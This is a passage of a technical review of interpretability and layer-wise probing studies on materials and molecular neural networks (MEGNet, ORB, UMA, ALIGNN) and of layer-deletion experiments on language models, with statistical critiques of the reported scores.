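A tree of depth 1 applies a single yes-or-no test. Suppose the test is whether the mean electron affinity is above 1 electronvolt, and 17 of the high-activation materials and 4 of the low-activation ones pass. The tree then classifies 17 + 16 = 33 of the 40 materials correctly, so the unit scores 0.825.

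The procedure takes little compute and needs no human judgement, but it uses only about 0.06% of the materials for each unit, so a high score is weak evidence of how the unit behaves on the rest. Replacing missing values with 0 can also mislead, because a rule that seems to detect low values may be detecting missing data.

D’Aquin and Klochko scored three kinds of feature: the layer's raw units, the cells of a self-organizing map and the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each map had 5 by 5 cells. For each cell, the two groups are the materials nearest to its prototype and those furthest from it. The autoencoders had three times as many features as the layer had units, compared with 32 times as many for the protein model ESM-2. They found the autoencoders harder to train reliably than the maps and suggest that better settings could raise the autoencoders' scores.

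### Scores at seven layers

The table gives the average accuracy of the 16 best trees of depth 1 for each layer and kind of feature. The widths follow from the layer names and the original program, in which a block prepares its state vector before it updates the atoms.

| Tested layer | Units | Raw units | Map cells | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block, activation function | unclear | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
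| Second block, preparing the state vector | 64 | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
| Second block, updating the atoms | 64 | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.795 |
| Third block, preparing the state vector | 64 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| Third block, updating the atoms | 64 | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.796 |
| First output step | 32 | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.814 |
| Second output step | 16 | 0.744 | 0.779 | 0.788 |

d’Aquin and Klochko write that the earliest and latest of these layers score lower with all three methods. That is true of the maps, which score 0.815 and 0.779 at the ends and between 0.847 and 0.868 elsewhere. It is also true of the autoencoders, but the last layer is only 0.007 below the atom update in the second block, or about a quarter of one material out of 40. For the raw units the claim doesn't hold, because both atom updates in the middle of the network score 0.743 as well.

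The study has no scores for MEGNet's actual input or output. The element embeddings and the first preparatory steps come before the first tested layer in the table, and the predicted energy comes after the last one.

Maps beat autoencoders at six of the seven layers, and raw units always came last. When d'Aquin and Klochko averaged the 175 best trees for each method across all the layers, maps and autoencoders did about equally well. This comparison put the maps at a disadvantage because seven maps of 25 cells have exactly 175 cells, so every cell counted, while the other methods could leave out their worst features.

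Accuracy rose as the researchers increased the maximum depth of the trees from 1 to 5. This is poor evidence that longer rules describe the units better, since a tree of depth 5 can sort 40 materials into as many as 32 groups.

### Which properties the rules used

The next table lists the properties that depth-1 trees used most often. Those in italics describe the whole material, and the others are averages over its elements.

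| Tested layer | Raw units | Map cells | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block, activation function | electron affinity, abundance in Earth's crust, dispersion coefficient | *number of elements*, *formation energy*, *magnetisation* | atomic volume, electron affinity, proton affinity |
| Second block, state vector | element series, atomic radius, electronegativity | *number of elements*, *atomic density*, abundance in the sea | element series, dispersion coefficient, *magnetisation* |
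| Second block, atoms | abundance in Earth's crust, electron affinity, metallic radius | *magnetisation*, *whether the material is theoretical*, specific heat | molar heat capacity, dispersion coefficient, electron affinity |
| Third block, state vector | element series, electron affinity, *energy above hull* | *number of elements*, *magnetisation*, proton affinity | *number of elements*, *number of atoms*, element series |
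| Third block, atoms | electron affinity, abundance in Earth's crust, *conduction band minimum* | abundance in the sea, *magnetisation* | electron affinity, uncertainty of atomic weight, atomic volume |
| First output step | lattice constant, covalent radius, *energy per atom* | *number of elements*, van der Waals radius, heat of fusion | molar heat capacity, *magnetisation*, group in the periodic table |
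| Second output step | electron affinity, abundance in Earth's crust, metallic radius | atomic volume, *energy above hull*, molar heat capacity | electronegativity, van der Waals radius, *valence band maximum* |

d’Aquin and Klochko see no clear overall pattern, but they point out that electron affinity is plausibly related to formation energy. They also notice that the raw units and autoencoders share more properties with each other than either does with the maps. Their suggested reason is that an autoencoder cleans up features already present in the units, while a map describes the activation space more abstractly by grouping whole vectors.

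The units are very unlikely to represent some of these properties, such as an element's abundance in the sea or the uncertainty of its atomic weight, which have no direct bearing on formation energy. But each property has a value for every element, so a cut-off on that value splits the elements into two groups. If a unit responds to oxides, any property with an unusual value for oxygen may describe the unit well. A rule about crustal abundance may therefore be an indirect way of naming a few elements.

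MEGNet receives the atomic numbers as input, so all the element properties in the table are, in principle, available before the first block. If a rule about electron affinity works badly in an early layer, the likely reason is how that layer represents the elements, or the measurement itself.

The last tested layer contains information about formation energy, one of the properties in the knowledge graph. MEGNet predicts formation energy as a weighted sum of the 16 activations that follow this layer, plus a constant. In *Accelerating Materials Discovery with Bayesian Optimization and Graph Deep Learning*, a similar MEGNet model had an average error of only 0.026 electronvolts per atom, so a linear probe for formation energy would do very well on those activations. Yet formation energy isn't among the three most common properties in this layer for any of the three methods. Each unit may contribute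 a different part of the energy, and no single unit has to vary with the total.

### Four layers with nearly the same score

Four of the seven raw scores are 0.743 or 0.744, although the layers are supposedly spread over the whole network. The same four layers have electron affinity and crustal abundance among their three most common properties, while none of the other three layers has crustal abundance in its top three. This could be a coincidence, but the same pattern would also result if the researchers' program had saved nearly the same 16 activations under four names.

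The layer names suggest how that could happen. An update function has three steps, which a programmer would number 0, 1 and 2, but the tested layer in both atom updates is number 3, so the numbering must include something else. If it alternates between steps and activation functions (the fixed curves applied to each unit's result), number 3 is the activation function after the second step. All three layers that score 0.743 would then be activation functions.

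Suppose MatGL creates one activation-function object and uses it everywhere in the network. A program that records this object's output would receive a new vector each time the network uses it. If the program kept only the most recent vector, it would always keep the one from the end of the network, whichever layer it was meant to record. That vector comes straight after the second output step, the layer that scores 0.744.

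The formula of the activation function would explain why the scores match so closely. According to Materials Virtual Lab's *megnet.activations module*, it is

$$f(x) = \ln(e^x + 1) - \ln 2,$$

which always increases with $x$. The function changes a unit's activations without changing the order of the materials. The 20 highest and 20 lowest materials are therefore the same before and after it, apart from ties, and the trees should be nearly the same too.

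This explanation is a guess that someone could check by comparing the saved vectors. If it is right, the study tested at most four different layers, and its "earliest" layer is one of the latest. Three maps trained on the same activations would also have scored 0.815, 0.847 and 0.858, a range of 0.043 from chance alone. That range is larger than the gap of 0.032 between the first tested layer and the lowest-scoring map in the middle, so the early dip could be random variation in training.

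### Layer width and the best 16 trees

Layers with more units have an advantage because the score averages only the 16 best trees. At the second output step, that average includes every raw unit, while at a layer with 64 units it leaves out the worst 48. The wider layer would score higher even if the units in both layers were equally easy to explain.

Wider layers mostly have higher raw scores. The two 64-unit layers that prepare the state vector score 0.814 and 0.809, the 32-unit output step scores 0.778, and the 16-unit output step scores 0.744. The two atom updates score only 0.743, although their names imply 64 units. They would fit the pattern if their recorded vectors had 16 entries. The autoencoder comparison is also uneven, because a 16-unit layer gets 48 features and a 64-unit layer gets 192.

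This objection doesn't apply to the maps, because every map has 25 cells. Their drop from 0.863 at the first output step to 0.779 at the second is the study's best evidence of a late dip. It corresponds to more than three materials out of 40, averaged over 16 trees.

The 16 trees may be far from independent, however. During training, each material moves the prototypes within a radius that starts at 4 cells. The radius shrinks by 0.00004 at a time, presumably once per batch. Five passes through about 70,000 materials in batches of 128 make roughly 2,700 batches, so the radius would still be about 3.9 at the end. On a grid only 5 cells wide, nearly every material would keep moving nearly the whole map. Many cells could then have similar prototypes and share most of their 40 materials, so a chance result for one property would affect many trees at once. Training several maps per layer from different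 starting points would show whether the late dip is stable.

### What irrelevant properties would score

d’Aquin and Klochko conclude that the raw units are interpretable to some extent, "at least more than random". They don't report what random would be. For two groups of equal size, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, but their trees choose the best question from a long list of properties, and with 40 materials some irrelevant property will usually look useful.

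The paper doesn't contain a chance level, but one can calculate it. Let $F_{\mathrm{high}}(t)$ be the share of the high-activation materials for which a property is at or below the cut-off $t$, and $F_{\mathrm{low}}(t)$ the same share for the low-activation group. A rule that predicts "high" above the cut-off has the accuracy

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1 - F_{\mathrm{high}}(t)\bigr) + \tfrac12 F_{\mathrm{low}}(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bigl(F_{\mathrm{low}}(t) - F_{\mathrm{high}}(t)\bigr).$$

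The opposite rule reverses the sign of the difference. The best rule for this property therefore scores $0.5 + D/2$, where $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares at any cut-off. Statisticians call $D$ the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and its distribution for an irrelevant property is known exactly. With 20 materials in each group,

$$P\!\left(D \ge \tfrac{k}{20}\right) = 2\left[\binom{40}{20-k} - \binom{40}{20-2k} + \dots\right] \Big/ \binom{40}{20}.$$

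An accuracy of at least 0.75 requires $D$ to be at least 0.5, so $k = 10$ and a single irrelevant property reaches this accuracy with a probability of only 0.0123. But the best of 100 independent irrelevant properties reaches it with a probability of $1 - (1 - 0.0123)^{100} \approx 0.71$. The median best score is 0.725 with 50 irrelevant properties, 0.75 with 100 and 0.775 with 200.

Selecting the 16 best trees raises the chance level further. The next table gives the expected average for independent features, assuming each tree is scored on the same 40 materials used to fit it.

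| Features to choose from | Where this number applies | 50 properties | 100 properties | 200 properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | raw units, second output step | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 25 | every map | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 32 | raw units, first output step | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 48 | autoencoder, second output step | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 64 | raw units, 64-unit layers | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
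| 192 | autoencoder, 64-unit layers | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The paper doesn't give the total number of properties either. Its lists of the most common ones contain 34, and every category, such as an element's series, adds several yes-or-no properties, so a total between 50 and 200 is plausible.

By this measure, the raw units in the last tested layer (0.744) and the last map (0.779) score about what irrelevant properties would. The other maps score 0.815 to 0.868, above the whole range for 25 cells, which suggests that their scores reflect something real. Going from a layer with 64 units to one with 16 would by itself lower the expected raw score by about 0.035. The observed drop from the state-vector layers is about 0.07, so width could account for about half of it. Width could account for more if some units are truly easier to explain than others, because a wider layer would then have more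 of those units to choose from.

Small gaps between scores mean little. If scores depended only on chance, then with 100 properties the standard deviation would be about 0.027 for a single tree's score and about 0.007 for the average of 16 independent trees. A deviation of 0.007 is as large as the gap between the last autoencoder and the lowest-scoring one in the middle.

The assumptions behind the table could make its chance level too high or too low. Many of the properties are near-duplicates, such as the various atomic radii, so the effective number of properties is smaller than the count. The software also chooses each question by how pure the resulting groups are, which sometimes lowers accuracy slightly. Both would lower the true chance level. But the 20 most active materials may be chemically similar, for example compounds of the same few metals. They would then share dozens of properties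 whatever the unit represents, and a rule could easily separate them from the other group, which would raise the chance level.

This calculation depends on how the researchers scored their trees. If they scored each tree on materials it had never seen, an irrelevant property would score about 0.5, and nearly every number in the study would be impressive. The paper describes no held-out materials and no test with shuffled labels. Its introductory example, a language model that classifies biographies of painters, also suggests that the researchers held out no data. One tree in that example separates mainly socialist realists from other painters with a score of 92.5%, and another separates mainly Italian from Spanish painters with 95%. These scores equal 37 and 38 out of 40, and each tree had 40 examples in total. The scores fit testing on the training examples, though cross-validation, in which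 every example takes a turn in the test set, could give the same fractions.

The materials scores are harder to interpret. An average of 16 accuracies, each measured on 40 materials, must be a multiple of 1/640. The multiples nearest to 0.743 round to 0.742 and 0.744, so 0.743 can't be such an average. In all, 8 of the 21 scores are impossible for this reason. Some trees may have had fewer than 40 materials, or the scores may be averages over several runs. The paper also uses "precision" and "accuracy" for the same scores, which are normally different measures.

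d'Aquin and Klochko could test this directly by applying each tree, unchanged, to the next 20 materials at either end of the unit's ranking. A rule that describes the unit should still work on these materials, while one that fitted by luck should do much worse. Repeating the test on an untrained copy of MEGNet would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from training, since even a network with random weights responds to which elements a material contains.

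## Layer-by-layer probing of models of crystals and molecules

The dip in MEGNet's scores was measured on about 40 materials at a time and across layers of different widths. Stepurko and Laulainen probed every layer of two interatomic potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, using 154,875 crystals from the Materials Project, and kept a fifth of the crystals for testing. Some properties became harder to predict from the later layers, while others were easiest to predict from the last one.

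### Two potentials and nine properties

ORB-v3 has an encoder followed by five message-passing layers. Each of these six stages produces 256 activations per atom and 256 per bond, so differences in width can't explain differences in score. UMA-S has an embedding block and four interaction blocks, followed by a rescaled copy of the fourth block's atom vectors.

UMA represents each atom with 128 channels of nine numbers each. One number stays the same when the crystal rotates, three form a vector that rotates with the crystal, and five describe how stretched or flattened the atom's surroundings are. For most comparisons, Stepurko and Laulainen kept the first number and used only the lengths of the other two groups, which don't depend on orientation either.

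Both networks had learned to predict energies, forces and stresses. The researchers froze the networks, averaged each layer's vectors over each crystal and fitted gradient-boosted trees to predict nine properties from these averages. All the crystals had labels for eight of the properties, but only 12,853 had bulk moduli. Most of the labels come from quantum-mechanical simulations, so the probes also learn the errors of those simulations. For example, simulated band gaps are typically 30 to 50% too small.

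The table gives results for atom vectors alone, averaged over five retrainings of the probe. Gains are in $R^2$ for numerical properties and in macro-F1 (the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each class) for categories.

| Property | Meaning | Best ORB layer | Gain over ORB's encoder | Best UMA layer | Gain over UMA's embedding block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | mass per volume | 1st of 5 | 0.124 | embedding block | none |
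| Bulk modulus | resistance to pressure from all sides | 1st | 0.081 | embedding block | none |
| Magnetic-moment density | net magnetisation per volume | 1st | 0.028 | 2nd block | 0.003 |
| Formation energy | energy change when the material forms from its elements | 1st | 0.111 | final readout | 0.012 |
| Crystal system | which of seven symmetry classes the crystal belongs to | 3rd | 0.139 | 1st block | 0.014 |
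| Band gap | energy needed to free an electron | 3rd | 0.208 | final readout | 0.143 |
| Metal or insulator | whether the simulated band gap is exactly zero | 4th | 0.068 | final readout | 0.044 |
| Magnetic or not | whether the magnetic-moment density exceeds a tiny threshold | 5th | 0.044 | final readout | 0.035 |
| Energy above hull | energy per atom the material could release by turning into its most stable competitors | 5th | 0.715 | final readout | 0.196 |

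Probe scores for density and bulk modulus peak at ORB's first message-passing layer and at UMA's embedding block, then decline. The density score falls by 0.036 by ORB's last layer and by 0.045 by UMA's fourth block. The bulk modulus score falls by 0.013 in ORB and 0.015 in UMA. All four declines are larger than retraining the probes would explain.

They look negligible, but a small change in $R^2$ can hide a large change in error when the score is close to 1. If a property has standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error is

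$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sigma\sqrt{1 - R^2}.$$

For density, $\sigma$ is 2.75 grams per cubic centimetre. ORB's best atom-vector score of 0.981 corresponds to an error of about 0.38. A drop of 0.036 in the score raises the error by 70%, to about 0.64. In UMA the error nearly doubles. For bulk modulus, the error grows by only 12 to 15%.

In ORB, the probe score for formation energy hardly changes after the first message-passing layer, varying by only 0.002 across all five. Scores for the electronic properties take more layers to peak. With its best readout, the band gap score rises by 0.20 in ORB and 0.14 in UMA from the initial embedding to the peak. It then stays close to that peak in ORB, and UMA's final readout scores as well as any earlier layer.

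### What the first layer contains

ORB's encoder processes atoms and bonds separately. One small network turns each element's embedding into an atom vector, and another processes the length and direction of each bond. An atom vector therefore identifies only the element until layer 1, the first message-passing layer, adds information about the neighbours. UMA's embedding block adds a term calculated from the neighbours' elements and distances, so its atom vectors already contain some of this information at layer 0.

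Stepurko and Laulainen measured the difference by subtracting each element's average vector from the vectors of its atoms. This left 0.0% of the variance in ORB's encoder and 7.7% in UMA's embedding block.

A separate experiment on 40,000 crystals shows how much this affects a depth profile. It used linear probes on atom vectors at both ends of each network.

| Property | ORB encoder | ORB last layer | UMA embedding block | UMA final readout |
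|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.765 | 0.902 | 0.981 | 0.885 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.776 | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.915 |
| Magnetic-moment density | 0.651 | 0.717 | 0.763 | 0.721 |
| Formation energy | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.985 |
| Crystal system | 0.301 | 0.471 | 0.495 | 0.523 |
| Band gap | 0.358 | 0.730 | 0.587 | 0.763 |
| Energy above hull | 0.074 | 0.873 | 0.794 | 0.912 |

ORB and UMA score almost the same on density in their last layers but differently in their first, so comparing only the first and last layers would suggest that density becomes easier to read with depth in ORB and harder in UMA. The same is true of bulk modulus and magnetic-moment density. The table also shows that the late fall in the density score isn't specific to decision trees. With a linear probe, the score falls by 0.096 in UMA, about twice as much as with trees.

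ORB's first score for density is low mostly because the probe reads only the atom vectors, while the encoder stores bond lengths in its bond vectors. When the probe also receives the average bond vector, the first message-passing layer improves the density score by at most 0.03, compared with 0.124 for atom vectors alone. For energy above hull, adding the average bond vector reduces the total gain from depth from 0.715 to 0.31. The band gap score gains about 0.20 with or without the bond vector, so its low first score has some other cause.

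### Ordering by physical scale

Stepurko and Laulainen suggest that the best layer for probing a property depends on the property's physical scale. Density and bulk modulus depend mainly on which elements a crystal contains and how tightly they are packed. A network can estimate these properties from each atom's immediate surroundings and average the results. A band gap depends on how electrons behave across the whole crystal, so a network would need more steps to combine the relevant information.

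They caution that each additional layer both lets information travel further and adds another round of non-linear processing, and that their experiments can't separate the two effects. Separating them would take a network in which some layers process each atom without receiving messages. Energy above hull also fits the idea poorly, because it depends on which other materials could form from the same elements and so has no spatial scale within the crystal. In ORB, 0.30 of the total gain of 0.31 for energy above hull comes at the first message-passing layer, although the peak is at the last.

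The two magnetic properties are a further problem for the idea. One is the magnetic-moment density and the other is a yes-or-no label for whether that density is above a threshold, so their physical scale must be the same. Yet in ORB the density is easiest to predict at the first message-passing layer, with $R^2$ falling by 0.036 by the fourth, while the label is easiest to predict at the fifth. A likely reason is that $R^2$ depends most on getting the strongly magnetic crystals right, whereas predicting the label requires telling weakly magnetic crystals from non-magnetic ones. If so, the peak layer depends partly on whether the probe predicts the density or the label.

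A third potential, MACE-OMAT-0, gives the ordering some support. It has only two message-passing layers, and Stepurko and Laulainen probed it with 20,000 of the crystals. Density, bulk modulus and formation energy scored highest after the first layer, and band gap and energy above hull scored highest after the second. But the metal-or-insulator label, which comes directly from the band gap, scored highest after the first. The comparison isn't quite even, because both layers provide scalars but only the first also provides directional information.

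The kind of probe only slightly changes how the layers rank, but it affects their scores more. Linear probes and trees performed best at the same layer in 10 of 18 cases, and at layers no more than one apart in 16. At ORB's best layer for band gap, a linear probe scores 0.769 and trees score 0.890.

### How much pretraining adds

To find out how much of each score comes from training, Stepurko and Laulainen gave both networks random weights and repeated the procedure. They also trained the same kind of probe on Magpie descriptors, 132 statistics that describe a material's elements but not its structure.

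The table compares each trained network with its random version at the same layer and readout. The "error removed" columns are calculated from these scores, using the RMSE formula for numerical properties and one minus F1 for categories.

| Property | ORB random | ORB trained | UMA random | UMA trained | Elements only | Error removed in ORB | Error removed in UMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
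| Density | 0.952 | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.983 | 0.888 | 39% | 46% |
| Bulk modulus | 0.891 | 0.951 | 0.901 | 0.958 | 0.882 | 33% | 35% |
| Magnetic-moment density | 0.797 | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.839 | 0.816 | 13% | 11% |
| Formation energy | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.890 | 68% | 67% |
| Crystal system | 0.431 | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.817 | 0.520 | 34% | 53% |
| Band gap | 0.618 | 0.890 | 0.611 | 0.907 | 0.698 | 46% | 51% |
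| Metal or insulator | 0.832 | 0.909 | 0.839 | 0.914 | 0.845 | 46% | 47% |
| Magnetic or not | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 37% | 44% |
| Energy above hull | 0.564 | 0.948 | 0.552 | 0.960 | 0.296 | 65% | 70% |

Training raises $R^2$ by 0.27 to 0.30 for band gap but only by 0.03 to 0.06 for density, bulk modulus and magnetic-moment density. For density, the gain is 0.03 in ORB and 0.04 in UMA. A network with random weights already predicts density better than the elements alone do, because its input contains the distances between atoms and its random layers preserve much of that information. A high score for density in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned anything about density.

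The benefit of training differs less between band gap and density when measured by the reduction in error. Training reduces the error by 46 to 51% for band gap and by 39 to 46% for density. For formation energy, it adds less than 0.09 $R^2$ but reduces the error by two thirds. The smallest reduction is for magnetic-moment density, at only 11 to 13%. The conclusion that training matters far more for band gap than for density therefore depends largely on using $R^2$ as the score.

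The measured benefit of training also depends on the choice of layer. Random-weight ORB predicts energy above hull better from its encoder (0.684) than from its last layer (0.564). If the trained and random-weight networks each use their best layer, the benefit falls from 0.38 to 0.26.

The trained networks' scores for band gap and the metal-or-insulator label rise across the message-passing layers, while the random networks' scores stay nearly flat. Adding layers isn't enough to produce the rise, so it must come from what the trained networks learned.

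### The rotation test

UMA's initial scores for crystal system were much too high. A probe reached an F1 of 0.897 using all nine numbers per channel and 0.817 using the version that ignores orientation, while ORB's best was 0.622. The Materials Project stores its crystals in particular orientations, so the extra 0.08 might come from the probe recognising orientation rather than from additional information about symmetry in the directional numbers.

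Stepurko and Laulainen tested this by giving each of 1,000 test crystals its own random rotation, running the crystals through the network again, and reusing the probes they had already trained. Rotation doesn't change a crystal's symmetry class, so a sound probe should make the same predictions.

| Network and readout | F1 before rotation | F1 after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| UMA, all nine numbers | 0.902 | 0.408 |
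| UMA, orientation ignored | 0.834 | 0.813 |
| ORB | 0.639 | 0.631 |
| Random-weight UMA, all nine numbers | 0.853 | 0.318 |
| Random-weight UMA, orientation ignored | 0.660 | 0.652 |

With all nine numbers, the probe fell below the 0.520 that element statistics alone achieve on the full test set. It had relied heavily on how the database happens to position its crystals. The probe could use the same shortcut on a network with random weights, so a random-weight control would have revealed the problem less clearly, showing only that the architecture already gives a high score.

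The shortcut could also distort a depth profile, because a probe that used all nine numbers would receive inputs that depend more on orientation in later layers. Rotating a crystal changed UMA's full atom vectors by a median of 3 to 7% up to the third interaction block, and by 17 to 20% in the fourth block and the final readout.

The bond vectors in random-weight ORB's encoder predict crystal system with an F1 of 0.681, higher than any layer of the trained network, but this may well be another false gain. The encoder receives bond directions, and a random network has not learned to ignore the crystal's orientation. Stepurko and Laulainen report the rotation test for random-weight UMA but not for random-weight ORB, which needs the same check.

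UMA's remaining advantage over ORB is real but has no clear cause. Equivariance alone does not seem to explain it. UMA's architecture guarantees this property, which means that its vectors turn with the crystal, but MACE-OMAT-0 is equivariant too and scored only 0.540 on the smaller set of crystals, about the same as ORB's 0.545 and far below UMA's 0.760.

### A potential with 15 layers

ORB-v3 has only five message-passing layers, which leaves little room for probe scores to fall in the later ones. Kim, Park and Li (2025), in *Leveraging neural network interatomic potentials for a foundation model of chemistry*, probed its predecessor ORB-v2, which has 15 layers. They averaged each layer's atom vectors and used a small neural network called MODNet as the probe.

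| Property | Best layer of 15 |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of a battery electrolyte | 1 |
| Lithium diffusion | 2 |
| Formation energy (two datasets) | 3 and 3 |
| Highest vibration frequency of the crystal | 3 |
| Refractive index | 4 |
| Bulk modulus | 4 |
| Temperature at which a material becomes superconducting | 4 |
| Shear modulus (resistance to sideways distortion) | 6 |
| Band gap | 7 |
| Energy needed to peel off a single sheet | 11 |
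| Three biological properties of molecules | 10, 13 and 15 |

In ORB-v2, probes for nearly all the material properties score highest in the first half of the network. The exception is the energy needed to peel off a sheet, which has only 636 examples. Scores for bulk modulus and formation energy again peak at earlier layers than those for band gap. Band gap scores peak near the middle of ORB-v2, but in ORB-v3 they are about as high at the last layer as anywhere. ORB-v3 may have too few layers, at five, to show the decline seen in ORB-v2, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

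Kim and colleagues found that ORB-v2's last layer usually had the highest error on the eight benchmark tasks for crystals. Errors also rose in the later layers with two other kinds of probe. The researchers chose layers by their scores on the same test folds that they report, which makes the best layer look better than it is. But chance wouldn't make the same layer come last on task after task, so the decline in ORB-v2's later layers is probably real.

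The size of the drop at the last layer is harder to judge, because Kim and colleagues rescale each profile so that the best layer has a value of 0 and the worst a value of 1. If the last layer is the worst, it gets a value of 1 whether it is 2% or 50% worse than the best.

ORB-v2 links atoms up to 10 ångströms apart, so information can in principle travel 30 ångströms in three layers and 70 in seven. The repeating unit of many crystals is only a few ångströms across, so the additional distance probably adds little information about the band gap. The band gap's later peak is therefore more plausibly due to extra processing than to information arriving from farther away.

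Kim and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the activations to explain why scores fall in the late layers. In most tasks, the last layer's vectors occupied a narrower region than those from the best-scoring layer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the network suppresses details that aren't needed for its own task. This can't fully explain the results for ORB-v3, where density gets harder to predict in the last two layers even though the vectors vary in more directions. Stepurko and Laulainen found that 9 principal components account for 90% of the variance in its encoder, compared with 120 in each of its last two layers, the highest number in the network.

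The late peaks for molecules are less certain than the early ones for crystals. Kim and colleagues compared how the vectors of individual atoms changed from layer to layer in one solid electrolyte and in caffeine. The changes continued into later layers for caffeine, which fits the later peaks. But two structures are too few to explain a general difference between molecules and crystals.

### Drug properties of molecules

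*Unlocking Chemical Insights* (Pinto, 2025), a larger study of molecules, found that the last layer is rarely the best. Pinto probed five networks for 22 properties that matter in drug development, such as solubility, absorption in the gut and toxicity to the liver. Three of the networks are interatomic potentials, including two versions of ORB-v3. The other two are transformers; one reads molecules as text, and the other also uses the positions of their atoms. The probe was TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables to predict missing labels from examples, without fitting or tuning for each new task.

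In 81% of the 110 combinations of network and property, at least one intermediate layer scored higher than the last layer. The best intermediate layer improved the score by 5.4% on average and by up to 28.6%. Pinto found no single depth that was best in every case.

The 81% sounds like strong evidence against the last layer, but it's about what luck would produce. He appears to have picked the best layer by its test score. If all $n$ layers of a network were equally good, chance alone would put an intermediate layer on top with a probability of $(n-1)/n$. The five networks have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers, so the expected share is

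$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{11}{12} + \frac{14}{15} + \frac{4}{5} + \frac{4}{5} + \frac{3}{4}\right) = 0.84.$$

The last layer was therefore the best about as often as any other layer would be if depth made no difference.

The average gains could also be at least partly due to luck. The two networks with the most layers to choose from had average gains of 7.9% and 6.7%, while the one with four layers had 3.7%. The property with the largest average gain, 19.8%, has only 666 molecules in total for training and testing. For mutagenicity, which has 7,255 molecules, an intermediate layer scored highest in only two of the five networks. Dataset size isn't the only factor, though, since the same was true of a property with about 1,000 molecules.

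Pinto also fine-tuned the networks by cutting each one off at a chosen layer and training the remaining part together with a new output step. An intermediate cut-off beat the full network in 71% of cases, by 8.5% on average across all combinations. The full network did best in the other 29%, almost twice as often as the 16% expected from chance. So although cutting a network short saves computing time, these results don't show that it usually improves the predictions.

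Some evidence suggests that the layers really differ. For each combination, Pinto compared the layers' scores before and after fine-tuning, and the median correlation was 0.60. If the differences between layers were only noise, and the noise in the two sets of scores were independent, the correlations would centre on zero. But both sets use the same test molecules, so some of their noise is shared, and three of the networks provide only four or five layers for each correlation. Choosing the layer on separate validation molecules would show how much of the 5.4% is real.

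### An ALIGNN network trained on refractive index

In *In Context Learning Foundation Models for Materials Property Prediction with Small Datasets*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) also used TabPFN to compare layers, but in a network that had apparently learned to predict the same property as the probe. The network, ALIGNN, is a graph neural network with four layers that process the angles between bonds, followed by four simpler layers, labelled GCN here, and a readout. The dataset contains the refractive indices of 4,764 crystals.

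| Stage | Average error at each successive layer |
|---|---|
| Angle layers 1 to 4 | 0.3088, 0.3065, 0.2952, 0.2921 |
| GCN layers 1 to 4 | 0.3130, 0.3149, 0.3141, 0.3118 |
| Readout | 0.2894 |

Li and colleagues describe this as an improvement from shallow to deep layers. The readout does have the lowest error, as one would expect when training directly optimizes the last step, as it does in an image classifier. But the error falls over the angle layers, jumps at the first GCN layer, and stays higher than at the network's first layer until the readout. The low scores are therefore in the second half of the network, before the readout.

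The jump coincides with a change in layer type, so the recorded vectors may differ in more than depth. The error at the readout is 7% lower than at the last GCN layer. If the network computes the readout from that layer, as their order suggests, the readout can't contain information about the crystal that the layer lacked. The lower error must then come from how the researchers pooled the vectors, or from the readout encoding the same information in a form the probe can use more easily.

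The experiment covers one property, and the differences may be within the noise. In another comparison on the same dataset, Li and colleagues report an error of 0.2743 for TabPFN with ALIGNN's final readout, compared with 0.2894 here. The two results seem to be for the same measurement, but they differ by 0.015, which is nearly as large as the improvement over the four angle layers.

### Which properties rise and fall

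For crystals, the evidence that probe accuracy falls in the late layers is strongest for density, where it fell in both ORB-v3 and UMA with tree-based probes, and also in UMA with linear probes. The fall is smaller for bulk modulus, and for magnetic-moment density it is clear only in ORB. Whether accuracy also rises in the early layers depends mainly on what the researcher counts as the first layer. Accuracy rises and then falls if the first layer's atom vectors identify only the element, as in ORB, but mostly falls if they already include information about neighbouring atoms, as in UMA.

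Scores for band gap and the two yes-or-no labels for metals and magnets start low and rise without clearly falling later, at least in networks with four or five message-passing steps. In the 15-layer ORB-v2, the band gap score declines after the middle. With atom vectors alone, crystal system and magnetic-moment density are the only two of the nine properties whose scores peak between the first and last layers in both ORB-v3 and UMA, but in UMA the first and last layers score less than 0.02 below the peak for either property. For the drug properties of molecules, the results so far don't establish a typical pattern across layers.

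## Interventions that remove, swap or edit layers

Researchers test whether a network's output depends on what a probe can decode by changing a layer and comparing the new output with the original. They can delete the layer or run it out of order, replace some of its activations with those from another input (patching), or add a concept's direction to its activations (steering).

### Deleting and swapping layers

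Layers are easy to delete from a transformer because each one only adds to the residual stream. When a layer is removed, the next one still receives a vector of the right size. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models.

1. Run a large sample of text through the unmodified model and record the probability it gives each possible next token.
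2. Delete one layer, so that the following layer receives the vector the deleted layer would have received.
3. Run the same text again and count how often the most likely token stays the same. Also compute the KL divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. Restore the layer and repeat with the next one.
5. For the swapping test, keep all the layers but run two neighbouring ones in reverse order.

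The models kept 72 to 95% of their original predictions, though this range appears to exclude results for the first layer. Models with more layers were more robust, and swapping two adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one layer.

The layers at either end of the network were more sensitive to these changes. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

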